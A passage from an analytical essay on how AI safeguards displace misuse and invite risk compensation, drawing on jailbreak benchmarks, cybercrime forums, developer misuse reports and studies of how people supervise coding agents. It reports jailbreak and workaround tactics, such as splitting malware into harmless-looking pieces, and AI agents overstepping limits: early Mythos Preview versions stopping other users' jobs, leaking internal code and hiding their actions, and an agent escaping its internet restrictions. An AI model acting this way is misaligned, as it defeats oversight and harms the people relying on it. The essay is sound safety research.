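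*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organization FAR.AI, measured how much protection varies between developers. The researchers tested four leading models with jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. The requests covered five areas: cyberattacks, explosives, and chemical, biological, and radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75 percent of the time in at least one area. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that experts had put together.

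| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Minimum estimate only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Minimum estimate only |

According to Timm and colleagues, the cost of defeating the safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. The two measured costs differ only about fivefold, so the hundredfold figure must include the models that did not fail, for which the researchers could calculate only a probable minimum cost. The true gap could therefore be wider for the attacks they tested. It could be narrower for a skilled attacker, because the tests left out methods that adapt to a model's answers.

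Timm and colleagues warn that people blocked by one model "could potentially shop around" for another. Their tests show that this is possible, but not that anyone does it, because the researchers sent all the requests themselves. Burglars usually have unprotected houses nearby too, yet most studies of burglary and other crimes found no sign that crime moved to the surrounding streets.

The same caution applies to the comparison of Grok 4.5 with the earlier Grok 4.3. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in the older model and none in the newer one. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. This is a difference between two models, and no offenders moved, so it isn't displacement, though it looks similar. It also doesn't show that the work on biology weakened the other safeguards, since the two versions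 may differ in many ways. And a weakness in one area is a poor substitute for a weakness in another, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon gains nothing from a model that will help with a cyberattack.

### How good the substitutes are

A blocked user can also download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify because the developer has published its weights. The developer cannot ban users or filter requests on a copy that runs on a private computer. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and found that the gap had been shrinking. It also reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Some of these offenders may never have tried a commercial service, so the finding does not show how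 many switched from one.

A model without safeguards may still not help a criminal much. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, ran 20,088 tests on 14 models for AISI. The tests covered romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. A language model graded the answers on a six-point scale, where a 4 meant a criminal could use the material immediately.

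Only 5.6 percent of all answers scored 4 or higher, compared with 22.5 percent for two open-weight models without safeguards. A scammer who switched to one of these models would get usable help much more often, but more than three quarters of the answers would still need work or be useless. These models are closer substitutes for some purposes than for others, and the tests covered only text.

### What people on cybercrime forums did

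The broadest evidence about actual behavior comes from forums where people discuss hacking, fraud and other ways to make money online. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched more than 100 million posts and found 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025. They analyzed about 3,200 of these closely and later extended the study to July 2026.

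At first, forum members had some success jailbreaking commercial chatbots. After late 2024, they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Discussion then turned to jailbreaks for open-weight models, which keep working because a downloaded copy doesn't change. But these models were generally slower and less useful, and they needed powerful hardware.

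The timing fits displacement, since people became more interested in open-weight models as commercial safeguards improved. But open-weight models were also getting better, which would have attracted some people anyway. Forum members had also moved the other way, toward mainstream models. In 2023 they were very interested in chatbots that sellers advertised as made for crime, such as WormGPT. From early 2024 that interest declined, and discussions of how to jailbreak mainstream models largely replaced it. People who want to misuse AI seem to care about quality as well as weak safeguards.

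Safeguards gave many forum members little reason to switch. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools and kept using scripts that others had written. More skilled members used chatbots mainly for ordinary programming, which safeguards against malicious requests are not meant to block. In 2026 they adopted Claude widely for this work, much as legitimate programmers did.

Hughes and colleagues did not count how many people gave up, switched models or returned to older methods. Forum posts would be a poor basis for such a count. Someone who gives up has no reason to announce it, and someone who finds a reliable way around a safeguard may keep it secret so that the developer doesn't block it. The study also covers only forums that anyone can join, and members of closed groups may be more capable.

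### Cases from developers' reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the closest thing to an observed switch. In mid-October 2025, a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and followed most of the original plan.

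The refusal did not prevent the campaign, but it is unclear what replaced ChatGPT. The user's reports on the wider operation mentioned Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, and also hundreds of staff, who could have finished the plan themselves. The campaign attracted very little attention, and the videos OpenAI found had only a handful of views. There is no way to tell whether ChatGPT's help would have made the campaign more effective.

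This case also shows the difference between a visible safeguard and a hidden one. The user saw the refusal and worked around it, but then revealed the operation to OpenAI by pasting reports about it into ChatGPT, and OpenAI banned the account. A refusal is like the advertised trackers in Mexican cars, while monitoring is more like a hidden tracker because the user cannot easily tell which requests will attract attention.

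An earlier report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes a group that appeared to move between developers. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z," and the next year Anthropic exposed an operation linked to the same people. OpenAI presents this as an example of how such groups can "hop between models." The order of events fits displacement, but the group might have been using both companies' models all along.

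OpenAI also found that people increasingly use several models together. One operation, probably Russian, returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. Using different models for different jobs counts as displacement only if a safeguard caused people to split the work that way.

Other people keep the same model and change what they ask for. When ChatGPT refused direct requests from a Russian-speaking malware developer, he asked instead for pieces of code that had innocent uses, which he probably combined elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given him abilities he could not have obtained from public sources.

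### The same model through another account

A banned user can return to the same model through someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a market in stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, moved their work onto keys they had taken from victims and used one key for about three weeks.

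These people switched accounts rather than models, and they may have done so without having been banned. Criminals would have reason to steal keys even if developers never closed an account, because a stolen key saves them money and makes the attack look like the work of the key's owner.

The trade in access also makes switching harder to measure, because buyers do not always know which model they are using. One group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Google reports that Xanthorox, an underground service marketed as an independent model, relies on jailbroken commercial ones, so a person who appears to have left a mainstream model may still be using it through an intermediary.

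Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's report involved the company's Fable or Mythos-class models, and that case was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The others involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have deterred people or pushed them toward Anthropic's other models, but differences in price or availability could also explain the pattern.

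### Who moves and who gives up

Developers' case reports cannot be used to estimate what share of blocked users switch, because developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. Records of bans would be a better starting point. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A developer could use such a list to look for owners who opened new accounts, but it could not easily tell those who gave up from those who moved to a competitor.

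A safeguard can be worthwhile even if determined people get around it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards cannot stop motivated attackers but add enough cost and trouble to make large-scale misuse harder. It is hard to build a business on a jailbreak that will fail within a week. They also point to people who sell sexual images of real women made without their consent, one of whom charged a dollar per picture in 2023. Customers would have less reason to pay if they could easily make the pictures themselves, although some might pay for convenience.

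Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these prices to see how well safeguards work. If the price rises after a service tightens its rules, the pictures have probably become harder to make. But the price could also rise because people who can no longer use the service start buying from the sellers instead, which would be displacement.

How much a safeguard achieves by discouraging casual users depends on how much of the harm they cause. Suppose 900 casual users of an image generator make one abusive picture each, and 100 determined users make 50 each. A new safeguard stops all the casual users, but the determined ones move to another model and make as many pictures as before. The number of people making abusive pictures falls by 90 percent, but the number of pictures falls only from 5,900 to 5,000, or about 15 percent. Discouraging casual users would achieve less against biological weapons,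 where one determined person could cause enormous harm.

A safeguard has a direct effect when casual users give up on the protected service. With diffusion of benefits, misuse of models that the safeguard does not cover would also fall. This could happen if an underground service secretly depends on a commercial model, because a better safeguard on that model would weaken the service too. Developers also share information about the people they ban, so an investigation at one company can help another find the same group. A person who gets one refusal may assume that other chatbots would also refuse, or that someone is watching. These are good reasons to expect some diffusion, but they are not enough to estimate how much.

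When a service tightens its rules, researchers could measure displacement and diffusion by using its closest substitutes as the buffer area and a similar market with unchanged rules as the control. They would also need to include older methods, since a scammer who goes back to copied scripts is still defrauding people. Researchers cannot observe how people use models on private computers, so they might have to count the results, such as the fake pictures or scam messages that victims report.

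## Do developers and users give better-behaved systems more freedom?

Developers and users often give AI systems more freedom as they come to trust them, but it is unclear how much of this is a response to better behavior. Anthropic supervised its Claude Mythos Preview model less closely than earlier models and considered it both its best-behaved model and probably its riskiest. The model was also much more capable, which would have encouraged wider use anyway. Users of coding agents approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, though they also interrupt more often. In theory, making AI safer could lead a developer to take so much more risk that a catastrophe becomes more likely. This can happen only if safety concerns restrain the developer, as events in 2026 suggest they sometimes do.

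### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest documented case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. By almost every measure Anthropic had, this was its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that most consistently acted as intended. Anthropic still thought it probably posed a greater alignment risk than any model it had released.

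To explain this, Anthropic compares two mountain guides. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because he is hired for harder climbs and can take clients to more dangerous places. Suppose the novice has an accident on 1 in 100 easy climbs, and the experienced guide would have half as many on the same route. If the experienced guide's clients choose routes five times as dangerous, he has an accident on 2.5 in 100 climbs.

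Anthropic gives three reasons why a more capable model can be riskier: it can do more damage when it does something wrong, it often works in ways that are hard for an ordinary user to follow, and it can do useful work alone, which gives people a reason to watch it less closely. Risk compensation explains only the third, because the first two would apply even if people watched the model as closely as before.

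Anthropic's staff watched the model less after early use convinced them that it was unusually reliable and well aligned. They came to use it widely, often with more access to tools and less frequent human interaction than they had allowed earlier models.

Early versions then caused a few dozen significant incidents inside the company. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single test job, it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal code on a public website against an employee's wishes. In rare cases, early versions tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic had not realized how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them.

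Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) judged the overall risk from misaligned actions by Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for previous models. All the most severe incidents involved early versions of the model, and Anthropic changed the model's training in response.

### Better behavior or greater ability?

This looks like an offset above 100 percent, because the model behaved better and the risk still rose. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and a company has good reason to give more work to a model that can finish harder tasks, even if it behaves no better than the old one. Anthropic attributes the risk mainly to the model's greater capabilities and the new uses they allow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also emphasizes that a more capable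 model can do more harm when it fails.

The comparison with mountain guides doesn't separate the two explanations either. An experienced guide is both more careful and more skilled than a novice, and clients presumably choose him for a hard climb because of his skill. Few people would ask a novice to lead them up a dangerous peak just because he had become more careful.

Better behavior probably still mattered. Anthropic's staff would have been reluctant to give so much access to a brilliant model that regularly deleted their files. Their trust in the model they used could have come both from how often it finished tasks and from how seldom it did damage, but Anthropic does not report how much each contributed.

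An experiment could separate the effect of better behavior from the effect of greater ability. Researchers could give staff two versions of a model with the same abilities, only one of them patched for some misbehavior, and record how much access people gave each version and how often they checked its work. If people gave the patched version more freedom, the researchers could test whether the extra freedom undid the benefit of the patch.

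Anthropic also became more careful in some ways. Before letting staff use the first version of Mythos Preview as an agent, it spent 24 hours testing the model's alignment, which it had not done with earlier models. It improved its monitoring too. People interacted with the model less often, but the company added other checks, so total oversight did not necessarily fall.

### How closely people watch coding agents

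There is more evidence about ordinary users, most of it from people who write software with coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action, such as changing a file or running a command, unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

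Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a person's request and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had changed how they supervised the agent and had not necessarily stopped supervising it.

That is plausible, but being able to interrupt an agent is a poor substitute for approving its actions beforehand when those actions are fast and hard to reverse. A user who is watching can stop an agent that has misunderstood a long task, but may be too late to stop it from deleting a database. Many interruptions also had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent of cases), and in another 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

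The difference between new and experienced users may also come partly from self-selection, as with people who choose to wear bicycle helmets. Users who dislike giving an agent much freedom may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions. The remaining users would then seem more trusting as a group, even if no individual's trust had changed.

Anthropic's data also allow a rough test of whether people give better models more freedom. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while a typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. If people had given the agent more freedom mainly because new models behaved better, the increase should have been faster after each release. But people may take weeks to notice an improvement, which would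 smooth out any jumps.

At Anthropic, the average number of times people intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This isn't clear evidence of risk compensation, because people could have watched the agent just as closely and found fewer mistakes to correct.

### Approval as a habit

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. But they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, so they evidently pay attention when a decision seems important to them. A quarter of sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

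Anthropic paid for a study of how well people check individual actions, in which 1,053 professional testers used the agent on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

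The model did not improve during the session, so the decline cannot be a response to better behavior. Fatigue may explain it. Or, after dozens of harmless requests, people may have learned to expect the next one to be harmless too, which would be closer to risk compensation. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same number of requests but including a few visible mistakes in one group's. If the people who saw mistakes stayed more alert, fatigue would not be the whole explanation.

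The testers were also working in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. The 13.6 percent figure may therefore underestimate the share of dangerous commands that people catch in their own work.

Two studies of software developers help explain why people check less. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, but also on the importance of the task, the possible consequences and the time they had. In an experiment the paper cites, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and most of the actions that went too far had a person's explicit approval.

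Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who review the finished code carefully can therefore still pay little attention to what the agent does while writing it, such as reading a file that contains passwords.

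Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review. If people stopped checking mainly because they felt safe, these developers should have checked more than others did. But people who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and have more requests to approve, so this result doesn't rule out risk compensation. The sample also wasn't representative of developers in general.

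People may also check less because they can't judge the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a developer who released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He read every line but admitted he was no judge of the language. A more capable agent lets people take on work they could not have done themselves, which can weaken their oversight even if they are as cautious as ever.

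### How much checking a patch can replace

Checking less is sensible when an agent makes fewer mistakes, because checking takes time. But a small reduction in checking can cancel a large improvement in the agent. Suppose an agent makes 10 harmful mistakes in 1,000 tasks, and its user checks every task and catches 80 percent of them, so two get through. If a patch halves the mistakes to five and the user still checks every task, only one gets through. If the user instead checks only three-quarters of the tasks, two get through on average, the same as before the patch.

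If the user now checks only half the tasks, she catches 40 percent of the mistakes and three get through, one more than before the patch. The offset is 200 percent, because the patch should have reduced the number getting through by one. If she checked three quarters of the tasks, the patch would have no net benefit, because as many mistakes would get through as before.

Whether people react this way depends on what they notice, which is one of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation among drivers. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of early Mythos Preview versions covering up misconduct in fewer than one in a million Claude Code sessions. Almost no users would see such a case, so they wouldn't notice a patch that halved the rate, just as drivers don't notice a steel beam inside a car door. They would notice if the agent stopped making common mistakes, and might then trust it in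 rare situations where it had not improved, like the drivers who relied too much on adaptive cruise control.

Unlike users, the developer counts rare misbehavior and knows when a patch has reduced it. The developer is therefore more likely than users to respond to such a patch by giving the system more freedom, unless it advertises the improvement to them.

Users may also compensate for safeguards outside the model. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. It replaces most requests for approval with an automatic check that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic presents greater freedom as one of the benefits, since the agent can work for hours without stopping. Wu and colleagues asked developers in their survey what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, developers wanted agents that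 people could limit, observe or reverse. So at least some developers expect to give agents more freedom if safeguards improve.

This compensation would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. In the study with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 89 percent of the 1,053 dangerous commands and let through 116, whereas the testers approved 910. With the automatic check, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through as under the testers' review. That multiple would be lower for a user who reviews requests more carefully than the testers did. A user who already skipped the requests has no checks to give up, so auto mode improves safety even more for them.

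Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. These figures are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and flagged sessions are not typical. Anthropic sells the product, so independent tests in ordinary work would be valuable.

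### Trammell's model

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell used a simple model to show how far risk compensation by an AI developer could go. One possible example he gave is training on people's preferences, which makes AI models more reliable and so may make companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. He did not claim that the effect is large in practice.

In the model, a lab decides how capable a system to deploy, C, after other people have determined the level of safety, S. The system either causes a catastrophe or works safely. The lab chooses C to maximize:

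expected value = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The first part, e^(−C/S), is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. It falls as capability (C) rises and increases as safety (S) improves. The second part is the value to the lab if there is no catastrophe, with a catastrophe worth zero. Trammell measures capability by its benefit, so each extra unit of C adds one unit to that value.

The constant k measures how much better the people at the lab consider life without the AI system than a catastrophe. It is zero if they consider the two equally bad. Most people would presumably put k well above zero.

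A small increase in C raises the value of success at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab keeps increasing C until these rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is no greater than k, the lab deploys nothing, and survival is certain.

Suppose k is 1. At a safety level of 2, the lab chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is e^(−1/2), or 61 percent. When safety doubles to 4, the lab triples capability to 3, and survival falls to e^(−3/4), or 47 percent. If the lab had kept capability at 1, survival would have risen to 78 percent. The increase in capability therefore offsets about 178 percent of the gain in survival that the safety improvement alone would have produced.

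The lab's choice makes sense by its own standards. Raising capability to 3 gives it an expected value of 1.89, compared with 1.56 if it kept capability at 1. It accepts a lower chance of survival because success is now worth twice as much.

The result changes if something caps how far the lab raises capability. The cap could be a law, the limits of current technology, or a point beyond which more capability is not worth pursuing. The table shows the results for k = 1, with no cap and with a cap of 1.

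| Safety, S | Capability without a cap | Survival without a cap | Capability with a cap of 1 | Survival with a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 1 | 90% |

With a cap, safety work first makes things worse, because it leads the lab to deploy a risky system it would otherwise have withheld. Once the lab reaches the cap, further safety work can only help. Trammell sees a similar pattern in aviation. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Planes became safe enough for wide use, and later improvements made each flight much safer, partly because airlines gain little from flying more recklessly.

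The result also depends on k. If k is 0, the lab always sets C equal to S, and survival stays at 37 percent however safe the technology becomes. The lab fully offsets the safety gain, as in Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, although it is maximizing value and has no target level of risk. If k is negative, meaning the people at the lab consider life without AI worse than a catastrophe, safety work raises the chance of survival even without a cap. They were already taking enormous risks, so they increase capability by a smaller proportion than safety improves.

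These numbers depend on Trammell's formula for survival, in which doubling safety lets a lab double capability at the same risk. But a patch might make today's models safer and do little for more powerful ones, in which case the lab has less reason to deploy something more powerful. Trammell therefore suggests favoring work that makes systems safer at the capability level the lab was going to deploy anyway. Trammell also assumes that the lab responds immediately, but a new model can take months to build, and people benefit from the extra safety in the meantime.

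Overconfidence can make compensation worse. Suppose k is still 1, but the lab believes S is twice its true value. If the true safety level is 2, the lab chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, and survival is 22 percent instead of 61 percent. This is a reason for developers to measure how well a patch works before they rely on it.

### Are developers holding back?

The main objection to applying this model to AI is that developers may not be holding back. Risk compensation requires what one of Trammell's critics called "meaningful restraint," which means that safety concerns must be stopping developers from doing a lot that they would otherwise do. A lab that already builds and releases the most capable systems it can has no room to do more when they become safer, so nothing offsets the benefit of safety work.

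The critic added that much safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are. That could be valuable even if developers do hold back, because the most optimistic developer is the most likely to go ahead with something dangerous, and research that corrects its optimism makes it more cautious. Trammell's model covers only research that makes the technology safer.

Trammell largely accepted the objection for 2024, agreeing that there was little restraint then, but he thought this could well change. If future systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks, a cautious developer will have much more to gain from each improvement in safety, and compensation could become strong.

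This reply makes compensation a prediction about the future, which is hard to test now. But if developers begin to delay valuable products because of safety concerns, that would be a sign that Trammell's condition is closer to being true, and it would become more important to watch what they do after the concerns ease.

### Competition between developers

Trammell considers a lab with no rivals, but Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues have studied developers that compete. In the safety-performance tradeoff model, each developer decides how much to invest in safety and how much in performance. Better performance improves its chance of beating its rivals but can make a disaster more likely. A discovery that makes safety cheaper lets developers be safer at the same level of performance, but it also lets them increase performance. If they increase it enough, the overall risk rises.

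In a simpler invented contest, rivalry alone cancels a safety gain. Two labs compete for a prize of fixed value, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. The chance of survival is e^(−total capability/S), where S is the level of safety. A lab gets nothing if it loses or if there is a catastrophe. When each lab makes its best choice in response to the other, both choose a capability of S/2. Total capability is then S, so the chance of survival is 37 percent no matter how high S is.

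Neither lab gains from the extra danger. If both halved their capability, each would still have an even chance of winning, and the chance of survival would rise to 61 percent. But either lab could then do better by secretly building a more capable system. A lab without rivals would not face this pressure, because it could win with a barely capable system and almost no risk. A NASCAR driver has a similar reason to take more risks in a safer car when everyone else is racing harder.

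Trager, Emery-Xu and a colleague have also modeled races between countries for powerful technologies. In their model, risk grows when rivals know less about each other's capabilities and when a small lead is more decisive. But if a small lead is decisive enough, revealing the rivals' capabilities can either reduce or increase the risk.

Competition can also leave little room for compensation. If each developer already goes as fast as it can for fear of losing, better safety cannot make it go faster. Compensation is likely to be largest when developers want to win but still give up some speed or capability because they fear an accident.

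### Pauses and release decisions in 2026

Several decisions in 2026 suggest that developers do sometimes hold back. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The company says in the *System Card* that it restricted access largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and that its safety policy did not require the decision. This is good evidence of restraint, because Anthropic gave up possible sales by keeping its most capable model off the general market.

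Anthropic limited the model's release out of concern about misuse by outsiders, while trust in the model's behavior encouraged wide use inside the company. Anthropic also planned to develop the safeguards it would need to make later models generally available. If better safeguards lead to a wider release, the wider access will offset some of the safety gain. That would be risk compensation, though it could still be worthwhile if the added risk is small and many people benefit.

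OpenAI became more cautious after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, the company said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

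These decisions weaken the objection that developers are not holding back at all. They do not show that OpenAI would build far more without safety concerns, since a two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a type of model. The company may also have wanted to protect its reputation or avoid legal trouble. The shelved release is somewhat stronger evidence than the first pause, because OpenAI gave up a planned product after its own tests found a problem.

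OpenAI became more careful after learning that its systems were more dangerous than it had thought, much as Swedish drivers took more care when they first had to drive on the right. The pauses are therefore not risk compensation. If greater perceived danger slows a developer down, greater perceived safety might speed it up, but the two effects need not be equally strong.

What OpenAI does after a pause will be more informative. It said it would resume the work it stopped in September only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. If it resumes the same work under better safeguards, the risk should be lower than before. If the safeguards lead it to give agents more access than they had before the incidents, that would be risk compensation, and how much of the safety gain it offset would depend on how much risk the new access added.

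In February, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments about dangerous capabilities. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This reduces its commitment to restraint, but it is risk compensation only if Anthropic made the change because it believed its models had become safer. The condition about competitors suggests that Anthropic instead wanted to avoid losing its position by pausing while others carried on.
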